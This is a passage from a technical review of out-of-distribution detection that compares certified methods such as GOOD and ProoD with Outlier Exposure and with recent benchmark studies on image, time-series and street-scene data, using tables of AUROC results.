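The ordinary network had an unattacked AUROC of 84.3%, so full certification made detection without an attack much worse than no outlier training did. Bitterwolf and colleagues prefer the network with an 80% share. Its guarantee of 42.3% is below what a constant score would achieve, but it exceeds the 11.0% that Outlier Exposure reached under attack. Because the 42.3% is a lower bound and the 11.0% is an upper bound, this network is provably more robust than Outlier Exposure on this set and at this radius. The bounds don't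 show whether GOOD is more robust than ACET, because ACET's upper bound of 74.5% is above GOOD's guarantee.

Uniform noise was much easier to certify, even though the training outliers were tiny images. The guarantee was 95.3% with an 80% share and 99.0% with a 100% share.

The guarantees were also strong on photographs when the in-distribution data was simpler. For SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, GOOD with a 100% share guaranteed 97.3% on CIFAR-100, 98.1% on CIFAR-10 and 98.9% on classrooms at a radius of 0.03. It also classified house numbers slightly more accurately than the ordinary network (96.3% compared with 95.5%). House numbers differ enough from photographs that the classifier can have high confidence on house numbers while keeping its confidence low on photographs and small perturbations of them.

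For MNIST at a radius of 0.3, the guarantee was 99.4% on greyscale CIFAR-10 and 78.0% on Fashion-MNIST, but only 3.3% on EMNIST letters. On unattacked letters, GOOD reached an AUROC of 99.0%, compared with 92.7% for Outlier Exposure and 95.9% for ACET. GOOD's average confidence was 98.4% on digits and 27.1% on letters, whereas Outlier Exposure's was 87.9% on letters. None of these networks had seen letters in training. Certified training on tiny images thus improved the detection of unattacked near-OOD inputs for MNIST, although it had the opposite effect for CIFAR-10.

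The AUROC measured under attack also depends heavily on the attack used. For the published CIFAR-10 GOOD network with an 80% share, Bitterwolf and colleagues measured 48.2% on CIFAR-100 under attack. Meinke and colleagues later measured 63.9% at the same radius with their own attacks. The guaranteed AUROCs in the two studies were nearly the same, at 42.3% and 42.5%.

### The joint bound in ProoD

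GOOD's shallow classifier was about 90% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with about 95% for a standard deeper network. When Meinke and colleagues tried to train GOOD on CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed below 25%. Their method, ProoD, combines an ordinary deep classifier with a small certified yes/no discriminator, so the classifier itself doesn't need to be certified.

Let p(i|x) be the discriminator's probability that x is in-distribution, and p(y|x, i) the classifier's probability for class y. The combined probability has the same form as the ideal output of uniform-target training:

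$$p(y|x) = p(y|x,i)\,p(i|x) + \frac{1}{K}\bigl(1 - p(i|x)\bigr)$$

An attacker may push the classifier's probability p(y|x, i) all the way to 1, but no further. Substituting 1 gives a bound that depends only on the discriminator:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} p(y|x') \;\le\; \frac{K-1}{K} \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} p(i|x') + \frac{1}{K}$$

If interval bounds prove that p(i|x′) never exceeds 0.2, the confidence of a ten-class network is at most 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.28. The method needs one bound per image, whereas GOOD needs one for every pair of classes.

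Meinke and colleagues first train the five-layer discriminator on unaltered in-distribution images and on certified upper bounds on its output around the outliers. They then freeze it and train the classifier with the Outlier Exposure loss on the two networks' combined output. The classifier gives low confidence on unmodified OOD images. It can fail under attack, but the discriminator still limits the combined confidence.

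A discriminator trained this way gives genuine in-distribution images values of p(i|x) that are too low, which hurts ordinary detection. To correct this, Meinke and colleagues add a constant Δ to the discriminator's output before training the classifier, which multiplies the odds of "in-distribution" by e^Δ. They chose Δ = 3 for CIFAR-10 and Δ = 5 for CIFAR-100, using held-out images from the source of the training outliers. The correction greatly weakens the guarantee. With Δ = 3, a certified upper bound of 0.2 on p(i|x′) becomes 0.83, and the bound on the confidence rises from 28% to 85%.

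### What ProoD guarantees and what it costs

The next table gives AUROC in percent at a radius of 0.01. The outliers come from OpenImages for the CIFAR networks and from the remaining ImageNet categories for the nine-class set of ImageNet animals.

| In-distribution data | Unseen set | Outlier Exposure, unattacked | ProoD, unattacked | ProoD, attacked | ProoD, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
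| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 91.1 | 89.8 | 46.8 | 46.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 97.3 | 98.3 | 54.1 | 53.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothed noise | 99.9 | 99.9 | 38.8 | 38.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 77.4 | 76.6 | 17.4 | 17.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 92.3 | 91.5 | 19.8 | 19.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Smoothed noise | 99.5 | 98.9 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| ImageNet animals | Flowers | 96.9 | 96.9 | 58.0 | 57.5 |
| ImageNet animals | Cars | 99.9 | 99.9 | 66.2 | 65.7 |

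Certification lowered ordinary detection by at most 1.3 points here, and classification accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of Outlier Exposure's. Under attack, Outlier Exposure's detection fell below 3% on all of these sets. ProoD's attacked and guaranteed figures are nearly equal, so both are close to the true worst case, and no future attack at this radius can change the result much.

On CIFAR-10, the guarantees are close to the 50% that a constant score would achieve, and on CIFAR-100 they are far below it. The large Δ explains much of the weakness on CIFAR-100. The guarantees were stronger for full-size photographs of animals, even when the out-of-distribution images were flowers, which are hard to separate with certainty from pictures of insects sitting on flowers.

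On uniform noise, ProoD's guaranteed AUROC was below its AUROC under attack. For CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 99.9% without an attack and 94.7% under attack, but the guarantee was 35.0%. For CIFAR-100, the corresponding figures were 99.7%, 87.0% and 12.1%. Meinke and colleagues think a stronger attack might lower the attacked figures considerably. For ImageNet animals, the guarantee was 79.7%.

The discriminator alone offers better guarantees but much worse ordinary detection. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset, its guaranteed AUROC was 57.1% on CIFAR-100 and 65.6% on SVHN, but its unattacked AUROC was only 62.9% and 72.6%. It also transferred poorly from photographs to noise, with an AUROC of 53.8% on unattacked uniform noise. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution dataset, its AUROC on smoothed noise was 29.6%, well below chance. Meinke and colleagues compared ten architectures and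 found no relation between the discriminator's size and its guarantee.

With tiny images as outliers, ProoD's unattacked AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 rose from 89.8% to 96.0%, while the guarantee fell from 46.1% to 41.9%. The guarantee varied by about 0.8 points across five repeated runs, so the drop is probably real. For CIFAR-100 against SVHN, the guarantee rose from 19.7% to 33.9%, but this network used Δ = 1 instead of 5, so the effect of the outliers is unclear.

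None of these guarantees is useful at a normal operating threshold. When ProoD kept 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, attacks got 99.7% of the CIFAR-100 images and all of the SVHN house numbers past it. Its AUROC on SVHN under attack was still 54.1%, because the altered house numbers scored higher than the least confident 5% of CIFAR-10 images but lower than about half of them. Ranking images by confidence would therefore retain some information.

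### Low confidence far from the data

ProoD also removes the overconfidence that the ReLU theorem predicts for inputs scaled up without limit. The combined output is no longer a plain softmax over ReLU scores, and the discriminator's last layer is restricted to negative weights.

As in the original theorem, any input x multiplied by a growing factor β eventually enters a region where the discriminator follows a single linear formula. The neurons just before its last layer are ReLU outputs, so they cannot be negative. Along the ray, each one either stays constant or grows linearly with β, since a falling line would eventually cross zero. If at least one grows, its negative weight pulls the discriminator's output towards minus infinity. Then p(i|βx) tends to 0 and every class probability tends to 1/K.

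The proof requires at least one neuron to grow. Meinke and colleagues looked for exceptions by optimising 100 directions to keep p(i|x) high, but it fell to zero in all of them. They noticed no harm to accuracy or detection from the negative weights. When they moved away from CIFAR-100 images in random directions, all the networks except GOOD and ProoD approached full confidence. There is no proof that GOOD avoids this in every direction.

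### Larger radii and attacks on both kinds of image

A radius of 0.01 is small for research on adversarial examples, which commonly uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Meinke and colleagues tested their OpenImages networks at 8/255 without retraining. ProoD's guarantee for CIFAR-10 fell only from 46.1% to 39.2% on CIFAR-100 and from 53.3% to 46.9% on SVHN. The retrained ATOM and ACET networks for CIFAR-10 fell below 2% on both sets under attack.

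Another approach is to make the classifier robust to attacks on in-distribution images. Meinke and colleagues tested a published CIFAR-10 classifier that other researchers had made robust in this way at a radius of 8/255. Under attack at a radius of 0.01, its AUROC was 75.3% on CIFAR-100 and 84.0% on SVHN, far above the retrained ATOM and ACET networks. Without an attack, it scored 82.7% and 90.0%, below an ordinary network's 90.0% and 93.8%. Its classification accuracy was 87.4%. Adding ProoD's discriminator slightly improved all four AUROC figures and guaranteed an AUROC of at least 14.3% on CIFAR-100 and 17.9% on SVHN.

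In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri and colleagues (2022) let the attacker alter in-distribution images as well as OOD ones. At a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, almost all earlier detectors did worse than chance. They propose training a discriminator on a mixture of generated and real outliers. AUROC measures how often a detector ranks an in-distribution image and an OOD image correctly, and this attacker can reverse the ranking by altering either image. These AUROC figures are therefore not comparable with the worst-case AUROC used for GOOD and ProoD, which assumes that only the OOD images are attacked.

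## Recent benchmark audits and applied studies

Most experiments with training outliers use CIFAR classifiers and the same few test sets. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 used less familiar data, including apple leaves, sensor recordings and street scenes. None of them took its outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images or from noise, and only one includes a comparison with an adversarial method. But some control more carefully how the training outliers relate to the test data, which matters for measuring transfer.

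### Shifted images of known classes

An image can be unfamiliar to a classifier because of what it shows or only because of how it looks. A CIFAR-10 classifier has no correct label for a photograph of a lizard, but it has one for a blurred photograph of a cat, and most users would want it to recognise the cat. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured how Outlier Exposure affects both kinds of image. They trained a standard network on CIFAR-10 with and without Outlier Exposure. The outliers came from TIN-597, the outlier set of the OpenOOD benchmark, and the training had no adversarial step.

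Outlier Exposure improved detection on most of the six test sets with new classes (CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet, SVHN, Textures, Places365 and MNIST). It did not help on MNIST, and Li and colleagues think this is probably because handwritten digits differ so much from natural photographs.

The shifted images of known classes came from CINIC-10, the nine STL-10 classes shared with CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 distortions such as noise, blur and fog to CIFAR-10 images. Outlier Exposure lowered classification accuracy on these sets by more than 10%. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images also fell significantly.

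In the ideal case, uniform-target training would not reduce accuracy, because it flattens the class probabilities without changing their order. But the differences between them can become very small. Suppose a blurred photograph is 80% likely to be a cat and 20% likely to be a dog, but has only a 2% chance of being in-distribution, based on the density ratio. The ideal ten-class output is then 11.4% for cat, 10.2% for dog and 9.8% for every other class, so a small error in the network's output is enough to change the predicted class.

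The choice of outliers may have added to the loss. STL-10 and part of CINIC-10 consist of shrunken ImageNet photographs. If TIN-597 also comes from ImageNet, as its name suggests, the network may have learned to treat photographs that look like these as outliers, even when they show a CIFAR-10 class such as cats. This would not explain the loss on CIFAR-10-C, which contains only distorted CIFAR-10 images.

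Li and colleagues measured accuracy over all shifted images but not how many a detector would reject. If the detector flags most of the images that the network now gets wrong, the user loses coverage but is not misled. If it also flags many that the network gets right, the accuracy figure understates the harm. An outlier class, which the experiment did not include, might behave differently from the uniform target because it can flag an image without flattening the probabilities of the known classes.

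A network trained to reject grainy or blurry noise as outliers might also reject grainy or blurry photographs of known classes. CIFAR-10-C contains both kinds of photograph, so testing the CEDA and ACET networks on it would be a simple way to check.

### Features that separate one outlier set but not another

Li and colleagues argue more broadly that a classifier learns only the features that distinguish its training classes. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and a detector based on the distance between features had an AUROC of only 53.7%.

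Training on outliers can lead a network to learn more features, but those features may suit only the outliers used in training. Li and colleagues illustrated this with networks trained on ImageNet, searching for the directions in feature space that best separated ImageNet from one out-of-distribution dataset. Keeping only the best directions raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. However, the directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD, a set of ImageNet-like photographs of new classes, worsened detection on Textures and on iNaturalist, a collection of plants and animals.

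This experiment selected features for one dataset at a time from an already trained network. Outlier Exposure changes the network's features and usually draws on many kinds of images at once, so it won't necessarily settle on such a narrow set. The same paper's reported gains on SVHN and other datasets are evidence that some of what the network learns transfers. The argument shows that transfer isn't guaranteed, and MNIST is a case where it fails, but this doesn't mean that training on outliers is generally ineffective.

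Li and colleagues also tested an outlier class, again without an adversarial step. The known classes were keyboard and porcupine, and the training outliers were cups and skyscrapers, all from CIFAR-100. The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but had trouble rejecting hamsters and mice. They conclude that an outlier class works only if the training outliers are very similar to those seen at test time.

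Two kinds of outlier are too few to support such a general conclusion. Hendrycks and colleagues found that detection improved markedly between 10 and 30 outlier classes, and most surrogates used in practice contain far more. The similarity measure is also rough because it compares class names rather than images. For example, it may treat "mouse" as close to "keyboard" because of computer mice, although the CIFAR-100 images show the animal.

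### An explicit outlier class for apple leaves

In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) compared several methods on photographs of apple leaves, with four diseases and healthy leaves as the five known classes. The outliers were 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, a small collection of photographs that ImageNet classifiers confidently mislabel. The test sets were Stanford Cars, Textures and Flowers102. No method used adversarial training on the outliers. The table gives AUROC and FPR95 in percent. Shah does not say which of the two FPR95 definitions applies.

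| Method | Cars, AUROC | Textures, AUROC | Flowers, AUROC | Cars, FPR95 | Textures, FPR95 | Flowers, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax classifier | 48.2 | 77.5 | 41.5 | 100.0 | 94.2 | 100.0 |
| Separate yes/no output per class, no outliers | 75.1 | 84.4 | 79.4 | 90.4 | 66.0 | 74.5 |
| Outlier Exposure | 87.3 | 93.3 | 82.6 | 55.1 | 27.6 | 84.7 |
| Energy-based training on outliers | 93.8 | 94.2 | 95.2 | 30.6 | 23.1 | 21.2 |
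| Explicit outlier class | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Training with an explicit outlier class gave almost perfect results on all three sets. Shah calls this method an approximate upper bound and leaves it out of the ranking because it needs labelled outliers from the start. But Outlier Exposure and the energy method used the same 1,600 images in training, and the only label the extra class needs is "outlier", so its result should count as much as theirs.

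The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the extra class. The network with the extra class started from ImageNet weights and had a separate yes/no output for each class, which greatly improved detection even without outliers. Outlier Exposure used softmax and only fine-tuned the finished leaf classifier at a low learning rate, because training with it from the start was unstable. The extra class and Outlier Exposure performed almost identically when Bitterwolf and colleagues trained them under the same conditions, so the differences in training likely caused much of the gap.

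The size of the improvement over the ordinary classifier is also uncertain. The table lists that classifier's AUROC on flowers as 41.5%, but Shah's text gives 58%. The two figures add up to nearly 100%, which would happen if one calculation had reversed the ranking.

All three test sets were unseen in the usual sense, because none supplied training outliers. But they were not entirely new to the network, whose ImageNet pretraining had included cars and some flowers. Li and colleagues found that such overlap can affect results, with AUROC on ImageNet-OOD jumping for models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD comes.

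The test was also easy in one respect, because all the known images show apple leaves and none of the test images are supposed to. A network that recognises apple leaves in general could reject everything else without telling diseases apart. Leaves of other crops, or apple leaves with an unfamiliar disease, would be a harder test.

### Outliers from the same source as the known classes

If outliers come from the same collection as the known images, a network cannot recognise them by differences in resizing or compression. Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026) used this setup in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, with 100 ImageNet classes as known and 800 others as outliers. The unseen sets were iNaturalist, Textures and two collections of scenes.

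They compared Outlier Exposure with their own method, RecOE, which learns one set of feature directions for the known images and another for the outliers. RecOE classifies an image as foreign if the second set describes it better. Neither method perturbs the outliers adversarially. The table gives averages over the unseen datasets, at a threshold that accepts 95% of the known images as known.

| Method | AUROC | Foreign images accepted | Accuracy on known classes |
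|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 85.78% | 69.17% | 77.26% |
| RecOE | 80.78% | 63.57% | 78.90% |

At a practical threshold that rejects only 5% of known images, Outlier Exposure again performs poorly, catching 31% of out-of-distribution images. Its AUROC is still nearly 86% because that measure also counts thresholds that reject half of the known images or more.

For example, if 100 out of 10,000 incoming images are foreign, the detector flags about 31 of them along with 495 known images, so 94% of its alarms are false. If half of the incoming images were foreign, about 42% of the images it accepted would be foreign.

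The two measures also rank the methods in opposite order. RecOE catches more foreign images at the strict threshold, but Outlier Exposure has the higher AUROC, so it must catch more at some looser ones. Which detector is better depends on how many false alarms the user can tolerate. Shen and colleagues report no repeated runs for this test, so it is hard to say how stable the ranking is.

In their main ImageNet experiment, Shen and colleagues used all 1,000 classes as known and took the outliers from ImageNet-21K. Outlier Exposure, which its inventors had failed to make work on this task, reached an AUROC of 81.6%, compared with 76.7% for the plain confidence threshold. Part of the gain may come from the fine-tuning itself, because the network used for the plain threshold was a weaker classifier, with 68.7% accuracy on the known classes compared with 75.9% after fine-tuning.

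### Time series with outliers from the opposite group

In *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni (2026) designed a benchmark that separates the training outliers from the test data by type. It covers 158 time-series datasets, such as recordings of heartbeats, movements and sound. Each dataset in turn supplies the known classes, and the other datasets count as near OOD if they contain the same kind of signal and far OOD if they don't. A detector tested on the near group trains on outliers from the far group, and vice versa.

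This is a cleaner measure of transfer than training a detector on tiny images and testing it on CIFAR-100, because the outliers and the test data are different types of signal. The table shows the percentage of foreign series that HyperTF, the method Lunardi and colleagues propose, accepts at a threshold that keeps 95% of the known series. UCR signals have one channel, and UEA signals have several. The last column adds MixOE, which makes the outliers more varied by blending them with known examples.

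| Archive | Tested on | Outliers from | No outliers | With outliers | With outliers and MixOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCR | Near group | Far group | 12.91 | 12.56 | 12.54 |
| UCR | Far group | Near group | 2.12 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| UEA | Near group | Far group | 6.05 | 4.94 | 4.88 |
| UEA | Far group | Near group | 3.30 | 4.21 | 3.03 |

Training on far outliers slightly improved detection of near data in both the UCR and UEA archives. Training on near outliers improved detection of far data in UCR but worsened it in UEA. The near group usually contains fewer datasets, so its outliers are less varied. MixOE more than reversed the decline in UEA.

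The loss in UEA came entirely from signals the benchmark groups as "other", where the accepted share rose from 1.3% to 5.6%. Detection improved slightly for all five larger signal types. Training on a narrow set of outliers can therefore improve detection on most unseen data but worsen it on some.

HyperTF learns features that separate outliers from known examples and flags inputs whose features lie far from the known ones. It has no outlier class and does not perturb its outliers adversarially. Standard Outlier Exposure did much worse than HyperTF. Training on outliers of the wrong type made it worse even than an ordinary classifier with a confidence threshold, which used no outliers. On the near groups, Outlier Exposure accepted 72.6% of foreign series in UCR and 76.1% in UEA, compared with 67.0% and 62.5% for the ordinary classifier.

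Much of the difference between the two methods comes from how they score inputs. When Lunardi and colleagues scored the same HyperTF network by its top class probability instead of by feature distance, the share of near UEA data it accepted rose from 4.9% to 84.6%. Shah found a milder effect in the ordinary leaf classifier, whose features separated flowers from leaves with an AUROC of 81% although its softmax output was close to chance. A detector can apparently learn useful features that its class probabilities do not reflect.

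HyperTF also classified known series less well when trained with outliers. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 82.5% to 79.1% on UCR and from 81.7% to 80.7% on UEA.

To fit every dataset into the same network, Lunardi and colleagues stretch or shorten foreign series to the length of the known ones and copy channels if there are too few. Identical channels would make a foreign series easy to recognize, and they could appear in both the training outliers and the test data. Some of the measured transfer may therefore come from such traces of preprocessing.

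### Objects outside the outlier vocabulary

In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure and Transfer Learning*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on synthetic outliers transfers to real objects. They used ChatGPT to list 90 kinds of objects that would be unusual in a street, including animals and household items, and an image generator to paint them into real street photographs. They then trained the network, which draws boxes around objects and labels them, to assign the painted objects to an extra outlier class, without an adversarial step.

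Of the 90 kinds, 20 also occur in the real test photographs. Ilyas and colleagues removed those 20 and retrained the network. In a comparison run, they instead removed 20 kinds that do not occur in the test photographs, which left almost the same number of outliers. The table gives average precision, which would be 100% if the network drew an accurate box around every foreign object and raised no false alarms. The row without outliers comes from a related experiment with the same network.

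| Training outliers | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | LostAndFound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 2.4 | 5.2 |
| All 90 kinds | 48.7 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Without the 20 kinds that occur in the tests | 47.2 | 25.8 | 30.5 |
| Without 20 other kinds | 48.3 | 25.9 | 31.5 |

Removing the relevant kinds of outlier, those that appear in the test, lowered performance by at most 1.5 points, a small part of the total gain from training on outliers. With a second network, Grounding DINO, removing irrelevant kinds lowered performance on LostAndFound slightly more than removing relevant ones (4.1 points compared with 3.6). For that network, variety evidently mattered at least as much as including the objects that appear in the test.

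This is good evidence of transfer from synthetic to real images and from one kind of object to another. But both networks were pretrained on large collections of labelled photographs before training on synthetic outliers, so they may already have learned to recognise some of the removed objects. Some of the 70 remaining kinds may also be closely related to the removed ones.

The first network's average precision on known objects fell from 40.8% to 38.8%. The largest losses were for bicycles and trailers, two rare classes that the image generator had sometimes replaced with outliers. Buses are also rare, but the generator never replaced them, and their score fell by only 0.7 points. Part of the drop therefore comes from removing known objects from the training images, not from the outlier class.

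Mislabelled outliers also did harm. The generator sometimes painted another car where it should have painted an unusual object, which would have taught the network to reject cars. Ilyas and colleagues found 1,307 such cases, and correcting them raised the average precision for cars from 51.0% to 54.7%. Fukuda and Aizawa had found that detection could still work when the tiny images were heavily contaminated with known classes, but they tested on far OOD sets, where this kind of damage would be harder to notice.

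### Adversarially perturbed outliers

The comparison by Shen and colleagues also includes DivOE, a version of Outlier Exposure that adversarially perturbs the outliers to extend their range. These are the results, in percent, for a CIFAR-10 classifier with Tiny ImageNet as the outliers:

| Unseen set | Outlier Exposure, AUROC | DivOE, AUROC | Outlier Exposure, accepted | DivOE, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
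| Textures | 96.2 | 97.7 | 21.8 | 12.3 |
| Places365 | 91.8 | 91.5 | 44.9 | 45.0 |
| LSUN, cropped | 99.9 | 99.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| LSUN, shrunk | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| iSUN | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Perturbing the outliers clearly helped only on Textures. On ImageNet, DivOE raised the average AUROC from 81.6% to 82.0%. These differences are about as small as those between ATOM with and without its attack.

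As with ATOM, the shrunk LSUN and iSUN images were far easier to detect than Places365 images, possibly because shrinking left traces in them. DivOE's perturbation did not remove this difference.

In Shen and colleagues' study, Outlier Exposure reached 94.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, compared with 94.8% for the original network, so the large drop in accuracy that Li and colleagues observed is not inevitable. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned an already trained classifier for only ten epochs, which may have preserved what it had learned. They did not test it on shifted images.

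The findings about the variety and source of outliers probably also apply to adversarial training on tiny images. Changing an image by a few brightness levels does not change what object it shows, so the attack cannot add kinds of objects that are missing from the surrogate. The effect on shifted images of known classes is harder to predict. Adversarial training lowers the network's confidence on everything within the radius of each outlier, which could include more blurred or noisy images of cats. But it could also stop the network from relying on faint traces that such images happen to share with the outliers.

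These studies offer much less guidance on noise, because noise has no object types to add or remove. The closest equivalent of the time-series design would be to train on one family of synthetic patterns and test on another. In a small example of such a test, Meinke and Hein's network learned to reject raw noise but got worse at rejecting smoothed noise. None of the five studies attacked its test inputs, so they provide no evidence on whether robustness transfers.
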